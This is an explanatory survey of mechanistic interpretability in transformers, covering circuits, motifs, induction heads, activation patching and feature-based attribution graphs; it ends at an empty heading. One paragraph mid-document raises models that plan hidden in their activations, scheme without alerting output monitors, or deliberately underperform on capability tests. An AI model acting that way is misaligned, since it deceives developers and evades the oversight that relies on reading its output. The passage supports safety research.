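# Recurring circuits in transformers and how they combine into multi-step plans

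## Transformers, circuits, motifs and plans

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current large language models. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Training improves these predictions by adjusting the network's numerical weights. Because developers don't write the rules themselves, they end up with a working system but no description of how it works. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to supply that description by working out what the parts of a trained network compute.

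Researchers have identified small computations, called circuits, that recur in transformers. More recently, they have studied whether circuits combine into longer procedures, and whether a model that produces one word at a time ever selects a later word in advance and then produces words that lead to it. Their answers are hard to compare because authors use "motif" and "plan" each in several senses.

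### From a prompt to the next word

Given the prompt "The capital of Texas is", the model splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. This example assumes one token per word, so there are five. A lookup table called the embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) treat this vector as a communication channel and call it the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it by writing its negative.

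A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions, and nothing else in the network does. At the position of "is", a head scores that position against itself and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and copies in a mixture of what stands at those positions. For position i the output of a head is

h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j

where x_j is the residual stream at position j, A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j, and the matrices W_V and W_O fix what the head picks up and how it writes it down. Two further matrices, W_Q and W_K, produce the weights A. Where a head looks and what it carries away are therefore separate questions, and an investigator can study them one at a time.

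The second part of the layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position without access to other positions. After the last layer another table, the unembedding, converts the residual stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. For this prompt, a competent model gives "Austin" one of the highest scores. In a simplified account, attention heads at "Texas" first bring in the fact that "capital of" came before. An MLP at the same position turns that combination into a representation of Austin. A head at "is" then copies the representation to its own position, and the unembedding converts it into a high score for "Austin". Real models are messier, but in them too attention heads move information between positions, MLPs transform it, and the residual stream holds the intermediate results.

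All of that happens in one forward pass, which produces one token. To write a sentence, the model appends each token to the text and runs again. The number of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model) limits how many steps can follow one another within a pass. This limit doesn't apply across passes, because the model can build on words it has already produced. In a chain of thought, the model builds on reasoning it writes out before it answers, and a person can read the intermediate steps.

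A computation can, however, be spread over several tokens without being written down. Attention heads read the activations at earlier positions, which can hold far more than the identity of the word there. A vector at the end of a poem's first line can influence a rhyme eight tokens later without any trace of the rhyme in the text between. Visible reasoning and hidden preparation can both stretch across many forward passes, but a transcript shows only the visible reasoning.

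### Features, circuits and composition

To explain what a transformer computes, researchers break the vector of several thousand numbers that passes from layer to layer into features. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that stands for one recognisable property, such as a curve at a certain angle, the state of Texas or the end of a line of verse. Sometimes a single neuron is a feature. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that respond to curves of one orientation and to little else. They also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They explain this by superposition, in which a network has more properties to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each property across many neurons, with overlap between properties. In most later work, researchers therefore look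 for directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons.

The definition of a feature is still unsettled. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review of the field, Bereska and Gavves (2024) define features as units that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, but they also offer an alternative definition, in which a feature is anything a larger network would represent with a dedicated neuron. They also cite evidence against the idea that every feature is a single direction. Some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle and use the circle to do arithmetic with days.

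A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. The curve detectors are a good first example because their weights can be interpreted directly. Each one takes input from simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. When Olah and colleagues laid out the connecting weights as a small grid, the positive weights formed the shape of the curve. Earlier detectors with a similar orientation excite the later one at each point along that curve, and detectors with the opposite orientation inhibit it. As a demanding test of this explanation, the team set the weights by hand to match it and got units that behaved much like the originals.

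Circuits in language models are rarely this clear, partly because it is hard to decide what counts as a component. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), most studies have used whole attention heads and MLP layers as the nodes of a circuit, and newer ones use learned features. Neither choice is ideal. A single head, for example, can perform several unrelated functions, as a single neuron can.

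Small circuits combine into larger ones through composition, in which one component takes as input what an earlier component wrote to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues showed what composition adds by comparing very small transformers without MLPs. A model with no layers can learn only which token tends to follow another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". One layer of attention adds three-token patterns with a gap, such as "keep … in mind". A head of this kind makes systematic errors. If it raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it computes where to attend separately from what to output and so cannot favor only the correct combinations of three words.

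A second attention layer lets heads compose in three ways, because an earlier head's output can feed into a later head's queries, keys or values. The comparison of queries with keys determines where the later head attends, and the values are the content it moves. Composition through values only chains one movement of information to another. Composition through queries or keys is more powerful because it lets earlier computation affect where the later head attends. The induction head, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, depends on this second kind of composition and appears only in models with at least two attention layers.

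### Two meanings of "motif"

Olah and colleagues borrowed the word "motif" from systems biology and define it as a recurring abstract pattern in circuits. One of their examples is "unioning over cases". InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads in two separate pathways that inhibit each other, then merges the pathways in neurons that respond to either orientation. The same arrangement could work for any object that comes in two versions.

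They treated the idea that the same features and circuits form in different networks as a separate hypothesis, which they called universality. Their evidence, which they described as "anecdotal", was that curve detectors and one other simple kind of visual feature appeared in a handful of image networks. Bereska and Gavves merge the two ideas by defining motifs as repeated patterns that emerge across different models and tasks. This use of the word is now common, and it adds a claim about many models to a term that originally described shape.

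That claim has a weak and a strong form. Under what Bereska and Gavves call weak universality, models trained on the same task arrive at analogous solutions, but the circuits that implement them may differ with the architecture or even the random initialization. Under strong universality, the same circuits arise every time. Their review finds support only for the weak form. A circuit found in one model is therefore a good hint about what to look for in another, but it doesn't reliably indicate where the corresponding circuit will be or how it will be wired.

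*Network motifs* (Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues, 2002) gave the biological term a statistical definition, under which a motif is a pattern of connections that occurs in a network significantly more often than in randomised versions of the same network. The best-known example is the feedforward loop, in which A affects C both directly and through B. Milo and colleagues counted 40 such loops in the gene-regulation network of the bacterium *E. coli*. Randomised networks in which every gene kept its number of incoming and outgoing links had 7, give or take 3. In food webs, the loop was rarer than expected by chance.

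Counting the loop this way doesn't require knowing what it does. Milo and colleagues suggested that it might filter out brief, accidental signals, but their count doesn't depend on this. They also pointed out that their method would miss any pattern that matters to a network but isn't unusually frequent. An induction head, by contrast, is a motif because people know what it does and keep finding it, whether or not its wiring is more common than chance would predict. Papers on transformers use "motif" in both senses, and evidence that a pattern is a motif in one sense is not evidence that it is a motif in the other.

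### Chains, procedures and plans

In a chain, the result of one step feeds the next, as when a cook tastes a soup, finds it flat and adds salt. If she can do the same with a stew she has never made before, she has a procedure, which is a chain that works on new inputs. She has a plan when her idea of the finished dish changes what she does earlier, as when she salts the stock lightly because she means to add salty ham at the end.

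Watching a cook may not reveal whether she has a plan. One cook might undersalt the stock because she plans to add ham later, while another undersalts every stock out of habit, and for one evening the two would behave identically. To tell them apart, we have to intervene by convincing both that there will be no ham tonight and seeing which one adds more salt.

Language models offer candidates for chains, procedures and plans. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, and includes an example of a chain. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model goes from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. This would count as a procedure only if the same machinery also led from other cities to their state capitals. Even then, it would not be a plan, because it involves no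 looking ahead.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) study planning with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it gets to the noun. In the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, an openly available family of models, they found that features for "accountant" were already active at the word "is" and pushed the model towards "an".

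They contrast this with the Texas prompt. A model may well represent Austin as soon as it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from saying "Austin". But the model would produce the intervening word, "is", whether or not it knew the capital, so representing the answer early does not amount to planning. Some researchers have used a looser definition, counting any future word they could read from the activations as planned. That definition would count a great many ordinary predictions as planning.

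### What an investigator has to show

Calling something a recurring circuit that takes part in a plan involves five separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. The information is present. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from the model's activations. A successful probe shows that the property is there to be read. As Sharkey and colleagues stress, it does not show that the network uses it.

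2. The model uses it. Here the investigator changes the activation and watches the output. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, did both tests on rhyming couplets, with models from three open families. In the largest model of each family, probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break, before the second line had begun. The authors then replaced the activation at that point with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, switched rhymes. The others had the information at the line break and went on taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

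3. The circuit recurs. It might do so on other prompts, on other tasks, elsewhere in the same model or in other models, and a result about one of these says little about the rest. Even recurrence across prompts can be an artefact of averaging. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which a circuit matched the full model well on average over a task and poorly on individual examples.

4. The circuits compose. Two circuits can be active on the same prompt and have nothing to do with each other, so the test is to alter the result of the earlier one and see whether the later one follows. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, replacing the features for Texas with those for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento.

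5. The computation serves a future outcome. A representation of that outcome has to bring it about and also has to change the steps that come before it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, and no planning is involved. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise requires that suppressing the representation of a later word should alter the very next one.

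The third claim, recurrence, differs from the others because a plan that a model formed only once would still be a plan. But without recurrence, an investigator with one worked example cannot tell whether it is typical of the model or peculiar to the prompt.

The fifth claim matters most for safety because developers mostly check models by reading what they write, including any written reasoning. Latent planning, meaning planning held in the activations, does not appear in that text. Ma and Rui note that behavioural tests alone may therefore underestimate how much models plan. Hanna and Ameisen warn that a model could scheme, pursuing an aim its developers would reject, without alerting anyone who monitors its output. Sharkey and colleagues add the case of a model that deliberately underperforms on a test of its abilities, so that its output misleads the testers. Choosing "an" before "accountant"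 is very different from scheming or deliberately underperforming, but in either case an observer would have to look inside the model to find the plan.

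## Isolating one recurring circuit: the induction head

When "A B" has occurred in a text and the model reaches "A" again, an induction head raises the probability of "B". This is the best understood circuit in language models, and it appears in transformers of very different sizes, so it is a good example of how researchers isolate a circuit.

### Two heads in two layers

After the text "Tim Vance met Ann Porter. Tim", with one token per word, the obvious next word is "Vance". The model predicts it in two steps.

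In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The residual stream at "Vance" then encodes both the word itself and that "Tim" came before it. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Tim" attends to positions whose preceding word was "Tim". It therefore attends to "Vance" and copies it, which raises the score for "Vance" as the next word.

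One layer isn't enough, because heads in the same layer run in parallel and read the residual stream before any of them has written to it. At that stage, the position of "Vance" contains no information about the "Tim" before it, so no head can attend to "Vance" because it followed "Tim". A head could attend to the first "Tim" instead, but it could only copy "Tim" from there.

One-layer models copy more crudely. Their heads attend to earlier words that often follow the current one and make those words more likely to be predicted next. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in one such model mostly copied in this way. Unlike induction, this copying depends on word statistics learned in training. When the team gave a two-layer model a string of random tokens repeated three times, its induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one in an earlier repetition.

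### The same circuit in formulas

The score that determines how much position i attends to position j is

s_ij = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

where x_i supplies the query and x_j the key. Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrices out in pairs, which gives a query-key matrix W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K and an output-value matrix W_OV = W_O W_V. For a first-layer head, combining these with the embedding W_E and the unembedding W_U gives two tables over the vocabulary. W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E lists how strongly each token attends to each other token, and W_U W_OV W_E lists how attending to a token changes the score of every possible next token. With 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so in practice people look at the largest ones.

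In the second layer, x_j also contains what the previous-token head wrote. If e_j is the embedding of the token at position j, then roughly

x_j ≈ e_j + W_OV^prev e_(j−1)

and the induction head's score for position j gains the term

e_iᵀ W_QK^ind W_OV^prev e_(j−1)

Training has shaped these matrices so that the term is large when the current token matches the token before position j. The earlier head's output enters through x_j, on the key side, so this is key composition. The other two kinds have similar formulas:

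| Composition | Product of weights | What the earlier head changes |
|---|---|---|
| Query | (W_QK^later)ᵀ W_OV^earlier | What the later head matches against |
| Key | W_QK^later W_OV^earlier | Which positions count as a match |
| Value | W_OV^later W_OV^earlier | What the later head carries away |

To measure composition between two heads, Elhage and colleagues divided the size of the product by the sizes of the two matrices in it, where a matrix's size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ratio is near zero when the later head reads from directions in the stream that the earlier one doesn't write to. Most pairs of heads in their two-layer model showed no notable composition. The clear exception was a single previous-token head that fed the keys of the induction heads. The team later found a bug in the code for this measurement. After they fixed it, that connection remained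 but others appeared, including connections to two of the induction heads from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### How to find a circuit

Suppose an investigator knew none of this and had only noticed that a model completes the sentence about Tim with "Vance". They would start by choosing a number that tracks this behaviour. A common choice is the logit difference, which is the raw score (logit) of the right answer minus that of a plausible wrong one, here "Vance" minus "Porter". Zhang and Nanda (2023) recommend it in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, partly because it also exposes components that push against the right answer.

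The investigator then needs a second prompt that differs only in the fact of interest. "Ann Vance met Tim Porter. Tim" has the same words and grammar, but now "Porter" should follow. Comparing the two prompts cancels out what they share, such as being in English or calling for a surname. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with a sentence about the Louvre reveals the components that deal with the landmark, while comparing it with its Italian translation reveals those that track the language. Neither comparison reveals components that treat both prompts alike.

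**Ablation**, the crudest test, disables a component to see whether the behaviour survives. Setting the component's output to zero is simple, but later layers may rely on its usual average output, so zeroing it can cause damage unrelated to the task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) got noisy results this way and switched to mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over many similar sentences. If a head outputs a name, the average preserves the information that the output is a name but not which name it is. Removing any part of a network may do some harm, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing the damage with that from removing the same number of random components.

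**Activation patching** is more selective. The investigator runs the clean prompt and saves the activations, then runs the corrupted prompt, overwrites one activation with its saved value and lets the rest of the pass continue. With invented numbers, say the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt and −1.0 on the corrupted one. We copy over the previous-token head's output at the two surnames, and the difference rises to 2.2. The share recovered is

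(2.2 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.2 / 4.0 = 80%

So restoring the record of which first name preceded which surname is enough to bring back most of the behaviour. The induction head reads the same record, so patching its output at the final "Tim" might also recover 80%. Both figures would then measure the same signal at two points, and neither would be a head's separate share of the behaviour. This is why scores for different components can add up to far more than 100%.

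The experiment can also be reversed by placing corrupted activations in the clean run to see what breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and the first version denoising. Using only one of them can miss part of the circuit. If a behaviour needs two components together, restoring one has no effect, but breaking either one disrupts the behaviour. If either component is enough on its own, breaking one has no effect, but restoring either one recovers the behaviour.

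Ordinary patching alters everything downstream of the patched component. **Path patching** changes the activation for only one chosen recipient. In our example, we would send the previous-token head's clean output only to the induction head's keys. If most of the recovery remains, the two heads compose through keys. Path patching also distinguishes two arrangements that look identical under ordinary patching. In one, component A affects C only through B. In the other, called a feedforward loop, A affects C directly while B reads from A and boosts or dampens the result.

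Reading attention patterns and weights comes last, because patterns alone can mislead. A previous-token head, for example, looks trivial until one knows what depends on it. Elhage and colleagues used the weights as a separate check. If a matrix copies, some combinations of tokens should raise their own scores, which gives the matrix positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads in their model were at the extreme positive end, both for matching and for copying. They treat this as strong evidence but not proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some tokens it is supposed to copy.

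### From small models to large claims

Less than three months after Elhage and colleagues explained a circuit in a toy model, a largely overlapping team at Anthropic made the much bolder proposal that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large transformers (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*). By in-context learning they meant that a model predicts better the more text it has already read, and they measured it as the fall in loss, or prediction error, between the 50th and the 500th token.

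Weights are hard to interpret in models with MLPs, so the team defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated string of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise that token's score (copying). More than one kind of wiring can meet this definition. In GPT-2, the team saw evidence of a version built on query composition, in which an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it. Finding induction heads in two models therefore doesn't show that the heads are wired the same way.

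The most striking evidence came from training. Across 34 models, induction heads formed abruptly, in many cases between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same window, the models' advantage in predicting the 500th token over the 50th jumped from under 0.15 nats (a unit of log-probability) to about 0.4, and the loss curve showed a bump. One-layer models did not form the heads or show the jump. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, models that had passed this point got better at predicting repeated mentions of "the Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs" in the text.

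Induction heads and in-context learning may appear together because they share a cause. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" notes that this could be the moment when a model first learns to compose layers, which would make many other mechanisms possible too. The paper tests the link by changing the architecture so that each key can blend in the key of the preceding token, which removes the need for a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner. The paper also reports experiments that removed heads one at a time. In small models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from the induction heads.

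The causal evidence weakens quickly beyond that. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as medium for small models with MLPs. For its full-scale models, the paper has no ablations and as few as 15 snapshots of training, so it offers only correlations and some examples of individual heads. In a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, certain heads that copied random tokens also attended to matching words across English, French and German. Another head matched lines such as "June grape" and "blue pear" by category, putting about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier lines. These examples make it plausible that induction includes more than literal copying, but they don't show how much of a large model's in-context learning it explains.

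Later work has complicated the picture of a single, sudden transition. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models with about a billion active parameters each and found that the induction circuit reached its final size after 20 to 23 billion tokens on one training set and after about 6 billion on another. Attention sinks, where heads send their attention to the first token by default, formed more than ten times later on the first set, so an abrupt change in attention may be unrelated to induction. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that induction heads emerge later when contexts are longer. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found no consistent relationship between when the heads emerge and the model's final loss.

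The jump seems to have a gradual cause. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced induction heads back to the training examples that contributed most to them and found that these were spread evenly over training, not clustered around the jump. Moving influential examples from earlier or later stages into the critical window promoted the heads more than using random examples did. The heads kept developing even when 95% of the examples in that window were masked.

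### The challenge from function-vector heads

Many people use "in-context learning" more narrowly than Olsson and colleagues did, to mean picking up a task from a few examples. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a good model answers "small". Literal induction can't produce this answer because "small" hasn't appeared yet.

Function-vector heads offer another explanation. They produce a compact encoding of the task, such as "give the opposite", and adding that encoding to a prompt without useful examples can make the model perform the task. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To identify function-vector heads, the study used a form of activation patching. It shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated a task, inserted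 one head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

The top 2% of heads for induction and the top 2% for function vectors hardly overlapped, and seven of the models had no head in both groups. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the reverse was also true, so ablating one group partly disables the other mechanism. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still hurt accuracy a great deal, and the gap widened with model size. Earlier ablations had apparently made induction look more important than it was because they also removed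 heads that did both jobs.

This seriously weakens the broad claim, at least for few-shot tasks in models of this size, but it doesn't challenge the account of how induction heads work. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, the fall in loss over a long text, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different abilities under the same name.

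Induction may also help function-vector heads to form. In training snapshots of seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads and lost that behaviour as the new one grew, but no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that learning induction, the simpler mechanism, helps models learn the function-vector mechanism. They didn't test this by suppressing induction heads during training, and some function-vector heads never showed induction. They also considered whether the heads that changed simply do several jobs at once, but that fits poorly with how much removing pure function-vector heads harms performance.

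### A longer circuit from the same parts

Induction heads are also part of larger circuits. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is the indirect object, "Mary". They concluded that the model uses 26 heads of seven kinds to carry out roughly this procedure: list the names, discard any that occurs twice and output the one that remains.

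They worked backwards from the output using path patching. Three *name-mover heads* had the largest positive direct effect on the answer. At the end of the sentence, these heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it. To check the copying, the team fed them other names. The name was among a head's five highest-scoring words over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Tracing what feeds the name movers' queries led to four *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject), which steer the name movers away from "John". Patching these four heads made the name movers attend more to "John". The S-inhibition heads read from the second "John". There, *duplicate-token heads* attend back to the first "John", and induction heads, with the help of previous-token heads, attend to the word just after it. The outputs of both kinds of head encode the position of the first "John".

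All three kinds of composition appear in this circuit. Previous-token heads feed the keys of induction heads, induction heads feed the values of S-inhibition heads, and S-inhibition heads feed the queries of name movers. Induction heads usually predict the next word, but here their output points to a position. Altering only the position information from the induction and duplicate-token heads reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads directly. Changing the names while keeping the positions had less than 8% of that effect. Labeling a head by what it does on random tokens can therefore misdescribe what it does in a particular sentence.

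Ablation alone would also have misled the team by suggesting that the name movers hardly matter. When they removed all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They selected eight of these *backup name movers*, some of which had behaved quite differently before the removal.

If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, as this explanation holds, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. With "Mary had a good day" inserted between the two events, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from under 1%. An extra sentence about "John" had no such effect. The explanation still leaves out a lot. The circuit alone reproduced 87% of the full model's logit difference, but Wang and colleagues didn't analyse the MLPs, and the model can't do the task without those after the first layer.

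The model's success rate depends on the metric. Wang and colleagues found that the model scored the correct name ("Mary") above the other name ("John") in 99.3% of sentences, but gave the correct name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. One likely reason for the gap is that outscoring one other name is easier than outscoring every other word in the vocabulary.

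The team also found two *negative name movers*, which lower the score of the name they attend to. They guessed that these heads guard against confident mistakes. Researchers have since described similar behaviour as copy suppression, in which a head lowers the score of a word the model is about to repeat from the context. Other recurring types include successor heads, which give the next item in a familiar sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday", and retrieval heads, which copy a relevant detail from far back in a long text.

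## Tracing circuits built from features

Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small picks "Mary" in terms of 26 attention heads, but they left out the MLPs, without which the model can't do the task. MLPs are harder to analyze. GPT-2 small has nearly 37,000 MLP neurons, and many of them respond to things with no obvious connection. In another small language model, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so an investigator learns very little from seeing it active. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing* that whole heads and MLP layers are no better as units of analysis, because each also does many unrelated jobs.

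Many researchers therefore now use features, instead of the model's own parts, as the nodes of a circuit. They train a second network to re-express the activations as features, then trace how the features affect one another. In October 2026, a prominent researcher argued that this extra step is mostly unnecessary.

### Superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes this observed behavior from one proposed cause of it, superposition, which is the storing of more features than there are neurons.

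Two neurons, for example, can hold three features. Picture the features as arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with the two neurons' values as coordinates:

A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer detects A by multiplying the neurons' values by A's coordinates and adding the results. If only A is present, the total is 1. If only B or only C is present, the total is −0.5, and a unit that sets negative totals to zero removes the error. But if A and B are present together, the total for each drops to 0.5. The arrangement therefore works well only when features seldom occur together, as is the case for most concepts in text. For example, few sentences involve both cricket and tax law.

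*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that small networks trained on artificial data store rare features this way. The networks switch to superposition abruptly, and the features form regular geometric figures like the triangle above. The first neuron in the triangle takes part in all three features, so labeling that neuron alone would be of little use, and an investigator needs the three directions instead.

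### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that searches for such directions. It takes a vector of activations x, expands it into a much longer list a of feature activations, and rebuilds x from that list:

a = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on feature activity,

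‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i a_i

so only a few features are active at a time. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Nothing in the training requires these features to mean anything to people, but many of them do. Anthropic researchers first extracted interpretable features this way from a one-layer transformer. Eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

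For tracing circuits, a sparse autoencoder has a drawback. It describes the activations at one place in the network, and an investigator who has features before and after an MLP still doesn't know how the MLP turned the first set into the second. A transcoder fills that gap by imitating the MLP. It reads the MLP's input x and learns to predict its output y:

a = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec a + b_dec

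Only the target has changed, from x to y, but each feature now reads from one fixed direction (a row of W_enc) and writes to another (a column of W_dec). The dot product of one feature's write direction and a later feature's read direction gives the strength of the connection between them.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

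a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_(k ≤ ℓ) W_dec^(k→ℓ) a^k

Here ℓ is the layer, k runs over the layers up to ℓ, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If a model strengthens the same property over ten layers, ordinary transcoders may need ten features to describe it, while a cross-layer transcoder may need one. The resulting circuits are much simpler. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team trained cross-layer transcoders with 300,000 to 30 million features.

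### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph describes how a model arrived at one output token on one prompt. To build it, Ameisen and colleagues first replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder's reconstructions, which produces a rough copy of the model. For an 18-layer test model, the best copy's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy prompts, the team kept only those on which the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% probability.

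They then tailor the copy to a single prompt. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, they add the difference back in as an "error node", which nobody can interpret. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation factors (the numbers by which each layer rescales its input) at their values from the original run. The tailored copy now gives exactly the same output as the original, but the error nodes guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two work the same way inside.

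Freezing makes the arithmetic simple. With attention and normalisation fixed, the direct effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is

A_(s→t) = a_s · w_(s→t)

where a_s is how active the source is and w_(s→t) is the "virtual weight" between the two. The virtual weight adds up every route from what s writes to what t reads, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, that doesn't pass through another feature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4.0 and a virtual weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". Its direct effect is 2.0. If a "say a capital" feature adds 3.0 × 0.4 = 1.2 and everything else adds −0.4, the target's total input is 2.8. The target is active if that exceeds its threshold.

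Repeating this for every pair gives a graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens. The graph shows what attention heads move between positions, but not why they attend to those positions. For example, the model Ameisen and colleagues studied completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote their own initial, while "National" has hardly any influence. The team suspects that "National" matters mainly because it affects where the heads attend, which the graph leaves out.

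About a hundred features are active at each token position, so even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output, either directly or through other nodes. At the usual settings, it cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and lowers the explained share of behaviour by 20%. That can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A researcher then looks up the passages that activate each feature, labels it, and merges features with similar meanings and roles into "supernodes". A finished diagram may have fewer than a dozen supernodes, so it depends heavily on the researcher's judgement.

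The graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers suppress or boost a group of features in that model and compare the effects with the graph's predictions.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method with an unfinished sentence that calls for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Austin". The model would give the same answer whether it worked out the state and then its capital, or had memorised an association between Dallas and Austin or a similar sentence from its training data.

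In the attribution graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". Separately, features for "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capital cities. "Texas" and "say a capital" both activate "say Austin", which promotes the output "Austin". Both also promote "Austin" directly.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the two paths by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their normal values. They had fixed the labels and groups beforehand, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When the team suppressed "say a capital", the model stopped answering with capitals. The model therefore handles the state and the request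 for a capital separately enough that researchers can disrupt one without the other.

Damaging any necessary component could spoil the answer, so suppression alone doesn't establish that the "Texas" features represent the state. To test this, the team ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", which gave a matching graph that led through "California" to "Sacramento". They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The later step had used the new state to produce its capital, although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Features for places that aren't US states could also change the answer, but some had to be activated more strongly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into the circuit.

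The memorised association seems to exist too, since the graph contains direct positive connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypass "Texas". Together with the two-step route, they form a "coherent" feedforward loop, meaning that both routes promote the same answer. The swap left the Dallas features in place, but these direct connections weren't strong enough to keep the answer at "Austin". However, the team chose how strongly to activate California, so the experiment doesn't measure how much each route contributes on an ordinary run.

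### Structures that recur across graphs

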